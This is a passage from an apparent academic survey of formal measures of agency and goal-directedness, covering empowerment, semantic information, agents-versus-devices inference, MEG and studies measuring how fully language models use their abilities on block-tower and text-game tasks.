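| Time horizon | The number of actions before the sensor reading | How long to wait before measuring viability |
| Definition of survival | None | A function that gives the degree to which the system still exists |

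Designers supply the boundary for animats and Avida's organisms, but it is much harder to draw for patterns in a cellular automaton. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, concludes that researchers have no accepted formal method for picking out entities in a class of systems that includes cellular automata. Many methods identify patterns at one moment and then match them with patterns at the next, which usually fails when similar patterns such as gliders collide. Biehl proposes looking for patterns across space and time in which every part makes the other parts more probable. Biehl calculated this only for very simple two-variable systems, and notes that soap bubbles also have the property.

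For Orbium, calculating empowerment would also require deciding which changes are its actions and then varying them independently of what it senses. That may not be possible, since the cells that react to an obstacle are the same ones that move the creature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not need to separate sensors from motors, but they assume that the boundary stays fixed during a run, which does not suit a moving pattern like Orbium.

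The time horizon can greatly change either score. Over one step, an agent in a locked room has as much empowerment as one in an open field if no wall blocks that step. Over enough steps, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere and no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones. The bird's memory of its food stores might make no difference to its survival over an hour. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) also stresses that the result depends strictly on when one measures viability.

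Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, time and starting conditions that give the most semantic information. This would make the choice less arbitrary but also bias the results towards finding agents.

Semantic information, unlike empowerment, needs a definition of survival. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from the system itself, unlike a utility function that someone imposes on it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are more cautious and say that the scientist defines it. They choose low entropy, meaning that the system is likely to be in one of a few states. They admit that low entropy does not track identity, since a rhinoceros and a human being both have it. This definition would fail badly in Lenia. If every copy of a creature evaporated, they would all be in the same empty state, which has the lowest possible entropy, so the creatures would count as perfectly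 viable. A test of identity like the one Cool and colleagues used would work better.

Even with a good definition, semantic information concerns only one possible goal, survival. Polyworld's agents spend energy on finding mates, which spreads their genes but does not help them survive. Information about mates could therefore have negative value by this measure, although the agents' behaviour might depend on it as much as on information about food.

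### A measure based on active inference

Active inference is a theory on which organisms perceive and act so as to avoid states that would surprise them. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, draws on it to define an ideal agent as a system that minimises a weighted sum:

A = α · curiosity + β · empowerment + γ · mesa

Curiosity depends on errors in the agent's predictions. The last term stands for mesa-optimisers, which are parts of a trained system that pursue their own objectives. To score a real system, one would find a reward function that makes its behaviour optimal, then use STARC to measure how far that function is from the ideal agent's reward function. STARC first removes differences between reward functions that don't affect which behaviour is best. A smaller distance means more agency.

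Kapelko's evidence is a table of six aims, such as acquiring resources and preserving oneself, that would help with almost any other aim. The table assigns each one to curiosity, empowerment or both. This is weak support, because the two terms are broad enough to cover much behaviour, and Kapelko reports no experiment that scores an actual system. Kapelko also concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". For example, the agent is supposed to increase its empowerment while minimising a sum that includes empowerment, so the weight on empowerment would have to be negative, but Kapelko gives no values for the weights.

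Kapelko also argues that agency is likely to emerge when developers train large models. The argument relies on results about how large a network must be to approximate a smooth function. These results show that a large network could represent the ideal agent's function very accurately, but not that training would produce such a network.

Even if the formula were sound, it would measure how closely a system resembles one particular kind of agent. A program that only collected coins, by any route and despite any obstacle, would probably score lower than one that explored and kept its options open, even though the coin collector's behaviour would tend towards a single outcome far more reliably.

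## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Anyone who knows that a program collects coins can predict most of its moves, even if it keeps few options open. Dennett's intentional stance relies on this kind of prediction. Researchers have turned the stance into several calculations, which differ mainly in what they compare a goal with: other goals, a mechanical explanation, the system's inner workings or chance.

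### Attributing a goal to a pattern of cells

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to define what it would mean to satisfy everyone's preferences in a purely physical world, and chose cellular automata as the model. Nothing in a cellular automaton marks some cells as agents or lists what they want. Oesterheld therefore starts from any pattern at a given time and asks how probable it is that the pattern has a particular utility function u, which assigns a value to every possible history of the grid. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

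P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) · P(u) / P(pattern)

P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the pattern, and is lower for goals that take longer to describe. P(pattern | u) is the probability that an imaginary, roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this pattern there. The chooser is a substitute for the pattern's "true intentions", because Oesterheld does not think the pattern has any beyond its physical make-up.

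Suppose a region can hold 1,000 patterns. Half of them serve goal A equally well, only ten serve goal B, and the pattern in question serves both. The chooser would pick it one time in 500 under A and one time in ten under B, so the pattern is 50 times as likely under B. But if B takes ten more bits to describe than A, it starts out 1,024 times less plausible, and A ends up about 20 times as probable as B. Increasing disorder is hardly ever a plausible goal, because almost any pattern allows it, which makes any particular pattern unlikely under that goal.

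Nobody can carry out this calculation in full, because it requires the shortest description of every goal, which no program can compute in general, and a settled theory of rational choice, which philosophers do not have. It also has no option for explaining behaviour mechanically, without a goal. A pattern with no goal is supposed to get a utility function that ranks all histories equally, so even a motionless block has a utility function.

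### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a goal-based description of a system with a mechanical one. A device description states how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent description states a goal from which the responses follow. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, but the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent on this approach even if it only reacts to its inputs.

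Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal weight at the start and apply Bayes' theorem:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all candidate goals, and M_device is the same average over all candidate devices.

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and its own last move (four), which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, possible sets of fixed responses. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and took the best step towards it, with some rate of error. The researchers chose the triangle's paths themselves, then calculated how surprising each path was under the device and agent descriptions. The scores are in nats, which are like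 bits but use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
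| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct path, the gap of about 6.9 nats makes an agent roughly 940 times as probable as a device. The roundabout path still favours an agent, because few devices would have reached that balloon.

These verdicts depend heavily on which descriptions are compared. The agent description's score of 30.3 for the path that changes direction assumes that agents sometimes switch goals. If they never do, the score is 92.1 and the device description fits better. The wall-follower fits the agent description worse than the device description partly because all four candidate goals were balloons, and none was "stay close to walls". The random path came out as 92% likely to be a device because agent was the only alternative considered. Guessing that all four moves are equally likely would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either description.

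The wall-running organisms that Grabowski found in Avida would probably count as devices too, even though they often came close to their targets. Orseau and colleagues' comparison has an advantage here over a score based on success, because it depends partly on how an organism approached its target.

Orseau and colleagues describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power could turn any agent description into a device description by adding a planning program of fixed length. This would limit the agent description's advantage, however long the behaviour went on. They suggest penalising slow programs to weaken this effect. Whether something is an agent then depends partly on how hard it is for the observer to calculate what it will do.

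### Reading internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a goal is consistent with how a system works inside, instead of how well it predicts the system's behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting for reward without seeing the full state of the world. Their test goes as follows:

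1. Invent a world with hidden states, and assign to each internal state of the system a belief about them, in the form of probabilities.
2. Check that whenever an input changes the internal state, the belief changes exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.
3. Check that in every internal state the system's output is the best action, given the belief and the rewards in the invented world.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number m between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Read m as the machine's confidence that a hidden switch is in position 1. Suppose m is 0, so the machine is certain that the switch is in position 2, and it takes action 1. In the invented world, this action leaves the switch in either position with equal probability. The machine then receives an input that occurs with probability 1/5 if the switch is in position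 1 and 3/5 if it is in position 2. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence in position 1 should now be

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The machine's own formula, which has no terms for switches or probabilities, also changes m from 0 to 0.25. The results also match for every other state and input, and the rule for choosing actions is the known solution to this decision problem.

The invented world need not resemble the machine's real surroundings, so an agent with entirely false beliefs passes the test if it updates them correctly and acts on them sensibly. But the test is pass-or-fail and requires exact updating and optimal action, so an animal that reasons approximately would fail under any interpretation that describes its reasoning as approximate.

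McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) considered only outward behaviour in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. An observer imagines an environment with a success signal, which the system may be unable to see, and asks whether the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system passes this test for some imagined environment. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal.

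They also proved that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some environment if, and only if, the system is deterministic. For deterministic systems, the proof uses an environment where any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A marble, a broken thermostat and an organism that turns back after 127 steps would all be perfectly rational in an environment like this. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether it is possible, even in principle, to distinguish agents from everything else by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

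The theorem is a more serious problem for a yes-or-no test than for a comparison that penalises contrived goals. An environment that requires exactly 127 steps and then a turn takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so it explains nothing. McGregor and colleagues accept that such attributions would rarely be useful, and say their framework cannot yet rank attributions by how natural they are.

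Their work also shows why it is hard to infer beliefs and goals separately. Suppose a system needs only one success, and its first move may achieve it. If the move succeeds, the system enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the system enters room Y, where action B would bring the first. The system cannot tell the rooms apart, and it ends up in X nine times out of ten. Its best action is always B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible would conclude that it wrongly believed it was in Y.

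### How MEG works

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) gives a degree instead of a verdict. MacDermott et al. define it as the amount by which a goal improves on chance in predicting a system's choices. For a utility function U and a system with policy π (the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation), the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(D | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

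The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options in each. E_π is the average over the situations and choices that occur when the system follows π. The first logarithm is high if the goal predicts a choice well, and the second is the score for guessing at random.

π_β is the behaviour to expect from something that pursues U with a given degree of competence:

π_β(d | situation) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d)

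If β is 0, all options are equally likely. As β rises, better options become more likely, and in the limit the agent always takes the best one. For a series of decisions, the expected utility of an option also depends on how the agent is likely to act afterwards. The policies in this family are called "maximum entropy" because each is the most random one that reaches its level of utility. The only assumptions about the agent are therefore its goal and how well it achieves that goal. With the maximum taken over β, an agent that pursues its goal imperfectly can still receive a positive score.

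Consider a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that ignores the cheese and moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes the wrong way with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, the same as one that goes the right way with probability 0.8, because β can be negative and MEG does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. MacDermott et al. mention that a minus sign could mark cases of avoidance.

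They prove several properties:

- **Scale:** multiplying U by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. With β fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would look more goal-directed if the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1, although its preferences would be the same.
- **Range:** the score lies between 0 and the sum of ln n over all the decisions. It reaches the top if the system follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one.
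- **Influence:** the score is 0 for any outcome that the system's decisions cannot affect.
- **Intermediate goals:** if decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, a system scores at least as high for some goal about the earlier outcome as for any goal about the later one.

MEG's range allows higher scores on longer tasks, so anyone comparing two worlds should probably divide each score by its maximum. The last property lets researchers look for evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant outcome, but they cannot use MEG to tell whether a system pursues tomorrow's position as an end in itself or for the food it will bring next week.

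MEG does poorly with the marble in the bowl. If thick oil slows the marble so that it creeps back without overshooting, and each small movement counts as a choice between left and right, the goal of reaching the bottom predicts every movement. The marble then scores 0.69 nats a step, the same as the perfect mouse, because MEG compares the goal only with chance. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably not favour treating the marble as an agent, because the rule "move downhill" predicts its movements just as well. Dennett's idea was that the intentional stance should be useful, and a goal is not very useful if an equally simple mechanical rule predicts the same behaviour.

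### Two goals, one behaviour

MEG can also give the highest score to the wrong goal. For example, a hypothetical organism similar to the step-counter in Avida might face ten independent choices between two options, with the same amount at stake in each. One observer thinks its goal is to stay on the path, and another thinks its goal is to turn back after a certain number of steps.

On familiar paths, the two goals always predict the same choice. If the organism makes that choice every time, both goals predict its behaviour perfectly, and each scores 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 nats.

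Now lengthen the path so that the goals disagree about one of the ten choices, and suppose the organism turns back. "Turn back" still predicts all ten choices and scores 6.93. "Stay on the path" predicts nine, so its best-fitting policy makes the predicted choice with probability 0.9:

10 × (0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2) = 3.68 nats

A single wrong prediction reduced this goal's score by nearly half. But 3.68 is still well above chance, so someone who had tested only this goal might conclude that the organism was fairly good at staying on the path and had made one mistake.

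The result also depends on how often the goals predict different choices. If they did so only once in a hundred choices, "stay on the path" would score 0.64 nats per choice against 0.69, a difference that would be easy to miss in a small sample of behaviour. There would be no difference if behaviour were measured only on the familiar paths.

MacDermott et al. acknowledge this limit and also point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. They suggest computing MEG in deliberately altered situations. This idea is related to *Discovering Agents*, in which Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour to changes in how its environment works. A goal that still predicts the choices after such changes is more likely to be the right one.

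### Searching for an unknown goal

Observers often have no particular goal in mind. MEG can then take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those a small neural network can represent. A program adjusts the utility function and β together, in small steps, to improve the predictions. It may stop at a good goal without finding the best one, so the result is a lower bound on the maximum.

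MacDermott et al. tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and must reach the top right without entering the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards. It gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region and computed MEG for the optimal policy at each size.

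| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward (nats) | Best score found for any goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to succeed. The highest score that any goal gets hardly changes. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the reward the experimenters used.

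The highest score went to a goal that nobody had set, which is a problem if one hopes to recover a designed objective from behaviour. That goal may still be a fair description of what the policy does. The first row also shows that the search can miss better goals, since the true reward scored 37.8 but the search reached only 34.3 on average.

In the other experiment, the agent mixed random moves into the optimal policy. With one move in ten random, the score for the true reward was only 2.4 nats, while the best score for any goal was 26.1. When half the moves were random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, because the agent still made the best move most of the time. A likely reason is that MEG models an imperfect agent as making a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, whereas this agent erred as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and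 colleagues assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on how much reward it loses, which would fit this agent much better. Both methods therefore depend on an assumption about how agents make mistakes, and a system that makes them differently will look less goal-directed than it is.

The measure would be uninformative if it allowed any goal, because every deterministic system can be predicted perfectly by a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes, much as in the theorem by McGregor and colleagues. MEG avoids this by restricting utility functions to chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and excluding the actions. However, the score may be misleadingly low if the researcher leaves out a variable that the system's goal depends on. MacDermott et al. therefore interpret MEG as the evidence for goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, so a low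 score does not show that a system has no goals.

MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment to find out what a more or less competent agent would have done. This is easy for an animat or an Avida organism, because the experimenter can replace the controller and restart the world. Orbium poses the same problem for MEG as for empowerment, because nobody has settled which changes count as its actions.

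### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no refinement of these methods would make goal-directedness an objective property, partly because goals are vague. A mouse that wants cheese may or may not want cream cheese, cheese tomorrow, or cheese only with olives. Adding a condition can make any goal slightly more specific, and behaviour that fits the original goal will often fit the new one.

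Further tests can separate any two of these goals that would lead to different behaviour. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or just something yellow, the experimenter can offer it white cheese and a yellow block. Each test leaves countless other possibilities open, which makes the description of the goal less precise but not meaningless. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise holds that many similar attributions of belief may predict the same behaviour, with no fact about which is correct, even though observers can rule out others. A researcher can reasonably report that an organism follows food rather than a step count, and leave open whether it wants the food now or in general.

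Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases where having a goal and lacking one look the same. If the grid has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If the cheese becomes a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, all its choices do equally well. They worry that a behavioural definition would count the mouse as pursuing the cheese in the first case and the black hole in the second.

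MEG is zero in both cases. When every policy has the same expected utility, the predicted family contains only the random policy, which predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott et al. have proved this for outcomes a system cannot affect, but object that a zero does not show that the mouse has no such goal. They are right, since a hungry mouse in an empty grid may well want cheese, just as Okasha's salmon swims towards a stream that has dried up. But MacDermott et al. do not claim otherwise, and the obvious solution is to test the mouse in a grid that contains cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also think that the result for the black hole depends on how one models the mouse's choices. It does if the utility function can depend on which way the mouse went in, but then the goal is no longer just to reach the black hole.

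Interacting agents pose a more practical difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may be wondering the same about B. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but they need strong assumptions about what the agents know, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

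In a simulation, the experimenter can often avoid the loop. If each mouse responds to what the other did at the previous step, the causes run forward in time. The experimenter can then keep B's controller fixed, treat B as part of A's environment, and score A alone. The score measures how A behaves towards this particular B, so a prey animal might score quite differently against fast predators than against slow ones. The calculation could also still be very large, but neither problem makes the score meaningless.

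Their deepest objection is that any score depends on the chosen model. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by examining each of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables could count as causes of its actions, and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adapting. An observer can say that even a broken thermostat, which always gives the same output, has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

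Goal-directedness can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. Anyone who uses the same variables, utility function and test situations will calculate the same MEG, just as people who agree on a frame of reference will get the same speed. But physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for goal-directedness. Abel and colleagues have not yet formally defined a frame, and they leave open how to choose one, although they suggest predictive power as a possible criterion.

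The system itself also limits which descriptions work. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever a system can keep itself or its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, though these may be trivial. Different observers may choose different sets of good states, but Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns in the system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and suggests that, if one takes Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating something as an agent is good evidence that it is one. That seems too strong for a marble in oil, where the goal predicts the marble's behaviour perfectly but adds nothing to the physics.

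On balance, Rajcic and Søgaard have a good case against a single number for how goal-directed a system is, independent of any model, but a weaker one against comparisons within a stated model, such as whether "stay on the path" or "turn back" better predicts an organism's behaviour on paths of various lengths. They accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough for measurement as something mathematicians could contribute.

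### Watching goal-directedness emerge

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to start from behaviour rather than from a list of possible goals. They propose simulations in which several agents act on a shared environment. Researchers would vary the constraints and record whether behaviour persists, responds to norms and changes what happens, without having to assume that the agents have intentions. The idea comes partly from biology, where researchers have explained how bacteria move and flatworms regrow lost parts without attributing intentions to them. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite an experiment in which mouse brains tracked progress through a task without needing to represent a particular goal. If goal-directed behaviour can arise in this way, looking for a stored goal may be a mistake. They also support this suspicion with an experiment on neural network weights.

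Artificial life researchers have done something like this for decades, and their results support part of the proposal. Cool and colleagues found Orbium's avoidance by watching what the creatures did, and nobody would have found it by choosing and scoring a utility function.

Rajcic and Søgaard note that a simulation may not resemble the conditions a system will face later, especially if people start using the system in new ways. The step-counter on its familiar paths is a small example. They do not discuss a second difficulty, which is that a researcher must decide what a system persists in doing before recording that its behaviour persists. This brings back the choice of model. Beer made such a choice in deciding that a glider has still survived if it changes direction.

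## Behavioural measures applied to trained neural networks

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. It differs from gliders, digital organisms and animats in ways that affect every measure of goal-directedness.

People design a neural network's training objective. Gradient descent repeatedly works out how a small change in each weight would affect a score, and adjusts all the weights to improve it. In Tierra, by contrast, a program either left copies or did not. Knowing the training objective is not enough to tell what the finished model pursues, just as knowing that selection favours offspring would not have been enough to predict that Kanagawa and Doya's agents would be attracted to pitfalls.

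A trained network also does not have to sustain itself, unlike an animat, which runs out of energy if it forages badly. Developers may withdraw a model that performs badly, which is a kind of selection, but its weights normally stay in storage regardless of how a particular conversation goes.

It is also unclear whether the system being measured is the weights alone, one conversation, or a model together with its instructions, memory and tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that people use "agent" for systems that call tools, systems that pursue a multi-step objective independently and systems that adapt over time. Where researchers draw the boundary can greatly affect the result. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), GPT-4o had to find a username and password and log in to a website. It logged in on 137 of 182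 attempts with a memory of its previous step, and on none of 20 attempts without it.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | What it needs | What could supply it for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from disturbance | A disturbance, and an outcome to return to | Altered actions, distracting text or undone work; progress on the task |
| Semantic information | A boundary, and a definition of survival | Notes swapped between agents; nothing obvious for survival |
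| Empowerment | A set of actions, later observations and a time horizon | Logs of commands and the pages or messages that followed |
| MEG | A possible goal, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment | Files, accounts or positions that the model can affect; a test environment that can be restarted |

Recovery tests are the easiest to adapt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) covers the related question of whether an agent's behaviour holds up when researchers alter the grid world it navigates. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original objective. Researchers who train navigating agents already use a score similar to Lee and McShea's plasticity. As Lassiter and Bent explain, it divides the length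 of the shortest path by the length of the path taken and counts a failure as 0. An agent that takes 20 steps where 10 would do scores 0.5.

Semantic information is much harder to adapt. An experimenter could test whether agents use their notes by giving each agent the notes that another had made on a different task and measuring how far its success falls. But the experimenter would have chosen success as the standard, and semantic information was appealing partly because survival seemed to be the system's own standard.

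MEG needs a goal about something other than the system's own choices, so MacDermott et al. say that computing MEG for the text a model outputs would not be very informative. The goal should instead concern something the text affects, such as the contents of a folder. If the model follows instructions, its goal changes with the instruction, so the utility function must also take the instruction into account. MacDermott et al. also warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

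### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

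GD = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

The predicted score is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A GD of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model does no better than acting at random.

They tested models in a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about a tenth of the block's height. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers calculated the predicted score as follows:

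1. They asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors over many runs.
2. They took the true heights from a run of the tower task and added one of these errors, chosen at random, to each.
3. They picked the two blocks that then looked tallest and recorded the true height of that tower.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

Two blocks chosen at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring errors lower its predicted tower height to 17.4 cm, but its towers average 17.0 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) is (17.0 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.83. A model that was worse at measuring, with predicted and actual heights of 16.6 cm, would have a GD of 1 despite building shorter towers.

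Three other tasks require more abilities:

- **Cognitive Effort:** the model knows the heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible. The separate tests cover listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements.
- **Plan and Execute:** the model must also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
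- **Combined:** the same as Plan and Execute, but the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. According to *GDM paper*, an online comment on the study, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, which lowered their goal-directedness.

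The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then continued without taking more. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block is taller than 10 cm. One reading per block is a poor basis for choosing between them, because a single reading is typically off by about 0.75 cm and, with five blocks, each is on average only about 0.83 cm shorter than the next tallest.

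### Why the models fell short

Everitt and colleagues describe this as an unwillingness to use an ability, but models may also be bad at combining abilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, reports that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the task as a whole. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. They also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. This generally worked better than leaving the models to manage the whole task, so the length of the conversation does not fully explain the shortfall. But the models may have done better because they did not have to decide when to begin each subtask, which would suggest poor organisation as much as a lack of effort.

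Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when instructed to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it scored well below its predicted score. These results suggest that low effort is part of the reason for the shortfall, though the researchers tested only one model on one task.

In a more direct test of recovery, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher GD tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. The researchers also counted how many measurements each model took when its only task was to estimate a height. Ranking the models by this count gave largely the same order as the GD scores, but weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which looks like persistence. A habit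 can therefore give the same result as a goal, as with the rat that keeps pressing its lever.

A rerun on current models would probably be uninformative, because the best models of early 2025 were already near the maximum. Later studies have taken other approaches. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to choose tasks they rate as more motivating, put more effort into them and perform better on them. But models may give higher ratings to tasks they are good at, and GD was meant to avoid this confusion between ability and effort. In Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, agents built on some of the strongest models of March 2026 failed at hard building tasks, and the researchers suspect poor exploration was the main cause. This resembles the failure to gather information, but it does not show whether the agents could have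 explored better, because their abilities were not estimated separately.

### Empowerment from text logs

Song and colleagues more directly adapted empowerment, a measure from artificial life, to assess language model agents without writing goals for each environment. They expected empowerment to indicate general capability.

| | Original measure | Version for language models |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Information that actions carry into the future | The same |
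| Goal in the formula | None | None |
| Choice of actions | The mix that carries the most information | The mix that the model actually uses |
| Actions counted | A sequence of n | One |
| What the actions affect | The sensor reading after the last action | The state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely |
| Where it applies | A single state | An average over the states the model visits |
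| Calculation | From known probabilities | A neural network's estimate from text |

The most important change Song and colleagues make is to drop what *Active Inference* (2026) calls the "free choice assumption", the freedom to consider every possible mix of actions. They call the result effective empowerment, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes from potential empowerment. Unlike the original measure, effective empowerment depends on what the agent does.

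Effective empowerment is a problematic measure of goal-directedness because an agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores zero, since its action carries no information. For example, an agent that always turns left towards food at a junction scores 0 bits, while one that turns left or right at random and ends up in different places scores 1 bit. Song and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving the models many different goals and leaving the goal out of the formula, so that even a competent model's actions varied. The score can therefore depend on which goals the researchers chose.

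Their estimate works as follows:

1. They record what the model saw, what it did and what it saw at some later time.
2. A network turns each piece of text into a short list of numbers, which should be similar for different descriptions of the same state.
3. The network learns to pick out the true later observation from observations in other runs, once without knowing the action and once knowing it.
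4. The average improvement from knowing the action is the estimate of empowerment.

If knowing the action makes the observed future twice as likely, on average, that action contributes 1 bit.

They first checked the estimate in two text games where they could also calculate effective empowerment by counting. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a random square on a five-by-five grid with boxes. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, with four discs and 81 possible arrangements. The estimates tracked the counts with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. As in Klyubin and colleagues' simulations, boxes that the agent could move gave it more empowerment than boxes that it could not. When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, counting became very inaccurate because it treated each wording as a new state. The new method remained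 accurate, with a typical error on the grid of 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting.

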